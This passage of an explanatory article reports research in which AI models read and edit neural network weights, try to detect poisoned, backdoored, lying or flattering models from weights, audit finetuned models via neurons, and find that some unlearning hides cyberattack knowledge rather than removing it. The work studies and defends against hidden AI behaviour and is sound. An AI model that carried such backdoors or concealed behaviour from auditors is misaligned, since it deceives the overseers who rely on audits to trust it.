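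Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Among models of the same size, sparser ones were less capable, although larger sparse models were more capable and had smaller circuits. The researchers didn't know how to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing the simple circuits. So a transformer trained by gradient descent need not be as tangled as usual, but the method can't yet produce a competitive language model.

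### Giving the weights to another AI

Interpretability involves a lot of repetitive inspection, which AI systems could take over. On November 2, 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could go further and work directly with a network's weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which applies the idea to steering a real tractor, credits them with introducing the term "weight-space programming".

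*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarizes eight experiments. In one, Astra received only the printed weights of four small networks and named the game each played. In another, it changed 3.5% of the weights of a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Given Python and a limited number of runs on practice problems, Astra traced the repetition to one direction that the neurons in layers 15 and 19 added to the residual stream, and subtracted this direction from some of their output weights. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

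Most of this gain probably came from letting the model finish its answers, rather than from improving its mathematics. Kundu repeated the experiment with another AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and got a similar improvement, from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Claude made the choice of tokens more random and changed the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning, but it did not change the direction in layers 15 and 19. The added randomness alone raised the score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, none of Claude's edits helped.

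Two very different edits therefore reduced the same problem. Astra's diagnosis may still be right, but the higher score doesn't prove it.

### What the weight-reading models recognise

Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues had repeated several of the experiments at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra again named the right game for the original networks in all 12 attempts. It did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so it was using the weights.

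Most of the information, however, came from the input layer. These networks receive the game board as a grid, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Weights from inputs that are never active stay near their small starting values, so the size of the weights shows where each kind of object appeared during training. A person can see the same pattern by plotting the weights as a heat map. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) also notes that the model's prompt stated what each kind of input represented. It describes weight reading as "local arithmetic plus priors", meaning simple calculations combined with guesses about what is likely.

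Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games that the original study had not used. Astra recovered the layout of each board but missed most of the rules. For Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly inferred that the player caught a mole by stepping on it, when the player also had to choose the "do nothing" action while standing there. In one of three attempts at a shooting game, Astra correctly inferred that "up" and "down" fired shots, because those actions had strong, specialised weights even though the player never moved up or down.

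Kundu's tests gave clearer evidence of guessing. He showed Claude the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. Claude said "English" in all 15 attempts. But it recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, and its list of attention heads that copy earlier text included the right one in all 15 attempts. Claude was better at recognising a known mechanism than at identifying a network's training data.

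Astra can also write a network's weights directly, without training. One network it wrote for the video game Breakout has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to each turn the network back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network was easy to read because Astra had started with a clear strategy and encoded it in the weights, much as a compiler would.

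This worked far less well when the task had no short program. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits got about 50% right, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit got 82% and a trained network of the same size got 97%. An AI that can read and write compiled strategies may therefore not be able to read what gradient descent produces on tasks like this one.

### Looking for hidden behaviour from weights alone

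Reading weights would be most useful if it could reveal a dangerous behaviour that testing had missed. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, one clean and one poisoned to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They also trained adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Some made the model lie or try to scam people, and others contained a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Astra had to pick the bad one from each pair by reading the weights as text, without running any code. The last column of the table gives the probability of doing at least as well by guessing.

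| What Astra had to find | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter for lying or scams | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, very high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

The first result is strong, but the weights contained an obvious clue. The gibberish included rare tokens, so the poisoned model's weights for those tokens had changed, while the clean model's still looked like random starting values. Astra noticed the difference but mistook the rare tokens for the trigger. The 23 correct answers out of 32 are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 32 tests reused the same four adapters. Astra did not find the keyword or describe the bad behaviour in any of the tests.

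A model that has been tampered with slightly is harder to spot than one trained separately, and a real attacker would probably make small changes. Goworek and colleagues also warn that their work took three days, that AI models wrote most of the code and that many results rest on only a few runs. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi reached a similar overall judgement in *WeightBench* (2026) after testing models on 42 tasks. The best models could read small networks and write simple controllers, but couldn't yet reliably repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

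Tools can make the task easier. In the MIT experiments, Astra tried four times to tell from weights alone which of two language models flattered its users, and failed each time. When it could also look at attention patterns on prompts it had written, it identified the right model in all three pairs. Neel Nanda, whom Goworek and colleagues cite, thinks Astra is surprisingly good at traditional interpretability research, rather than having a new way of perceiving weights.

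### Using neurons to check finetuned models

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether individual neurons are useful for safety tasks. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using text that made them fire, automatic descriptions of them, and the words their output made more likely. The method needs no labelled examples or extra training, unlike a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

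The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This matches DeepMind's experience with autoencoder features. The neurons' output directions worked about as well as trained directions for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

The researchers also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original model. They used models that other researchers had deliberately given backdoors or other hidden behaviours, and the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. The comparison was possible because finetuning had mostly reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining, so a label learned from the original model could still be informative about the finetuned one.

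But deliberately altered models may make such tests too easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that finetuning on a narrow topic leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they added the difference between the finetuned and original activations to the model's activations, it wrote text resembling the finetuning data. An auditor could therefore learn what the training was about without seeing any hidden behaviour in action. Ordinary training covers many topics and may not leave such clear traces, so success on these test models doesn't show how well an auditor would do on a commercial one.

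Shone and Dunlap's final test involved "unlearning", further training that is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge. They examined public models trained to forget information useful for cyberattacks. These models gave fewer correct answers on a test of that knowledge, but with most of the methods they examined, the knowledge seemed to be hidden rather than gone. An auditor who looked only at the models' answers would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. For the methods that generalise, the researchers compare the mechanism to a backdoor.
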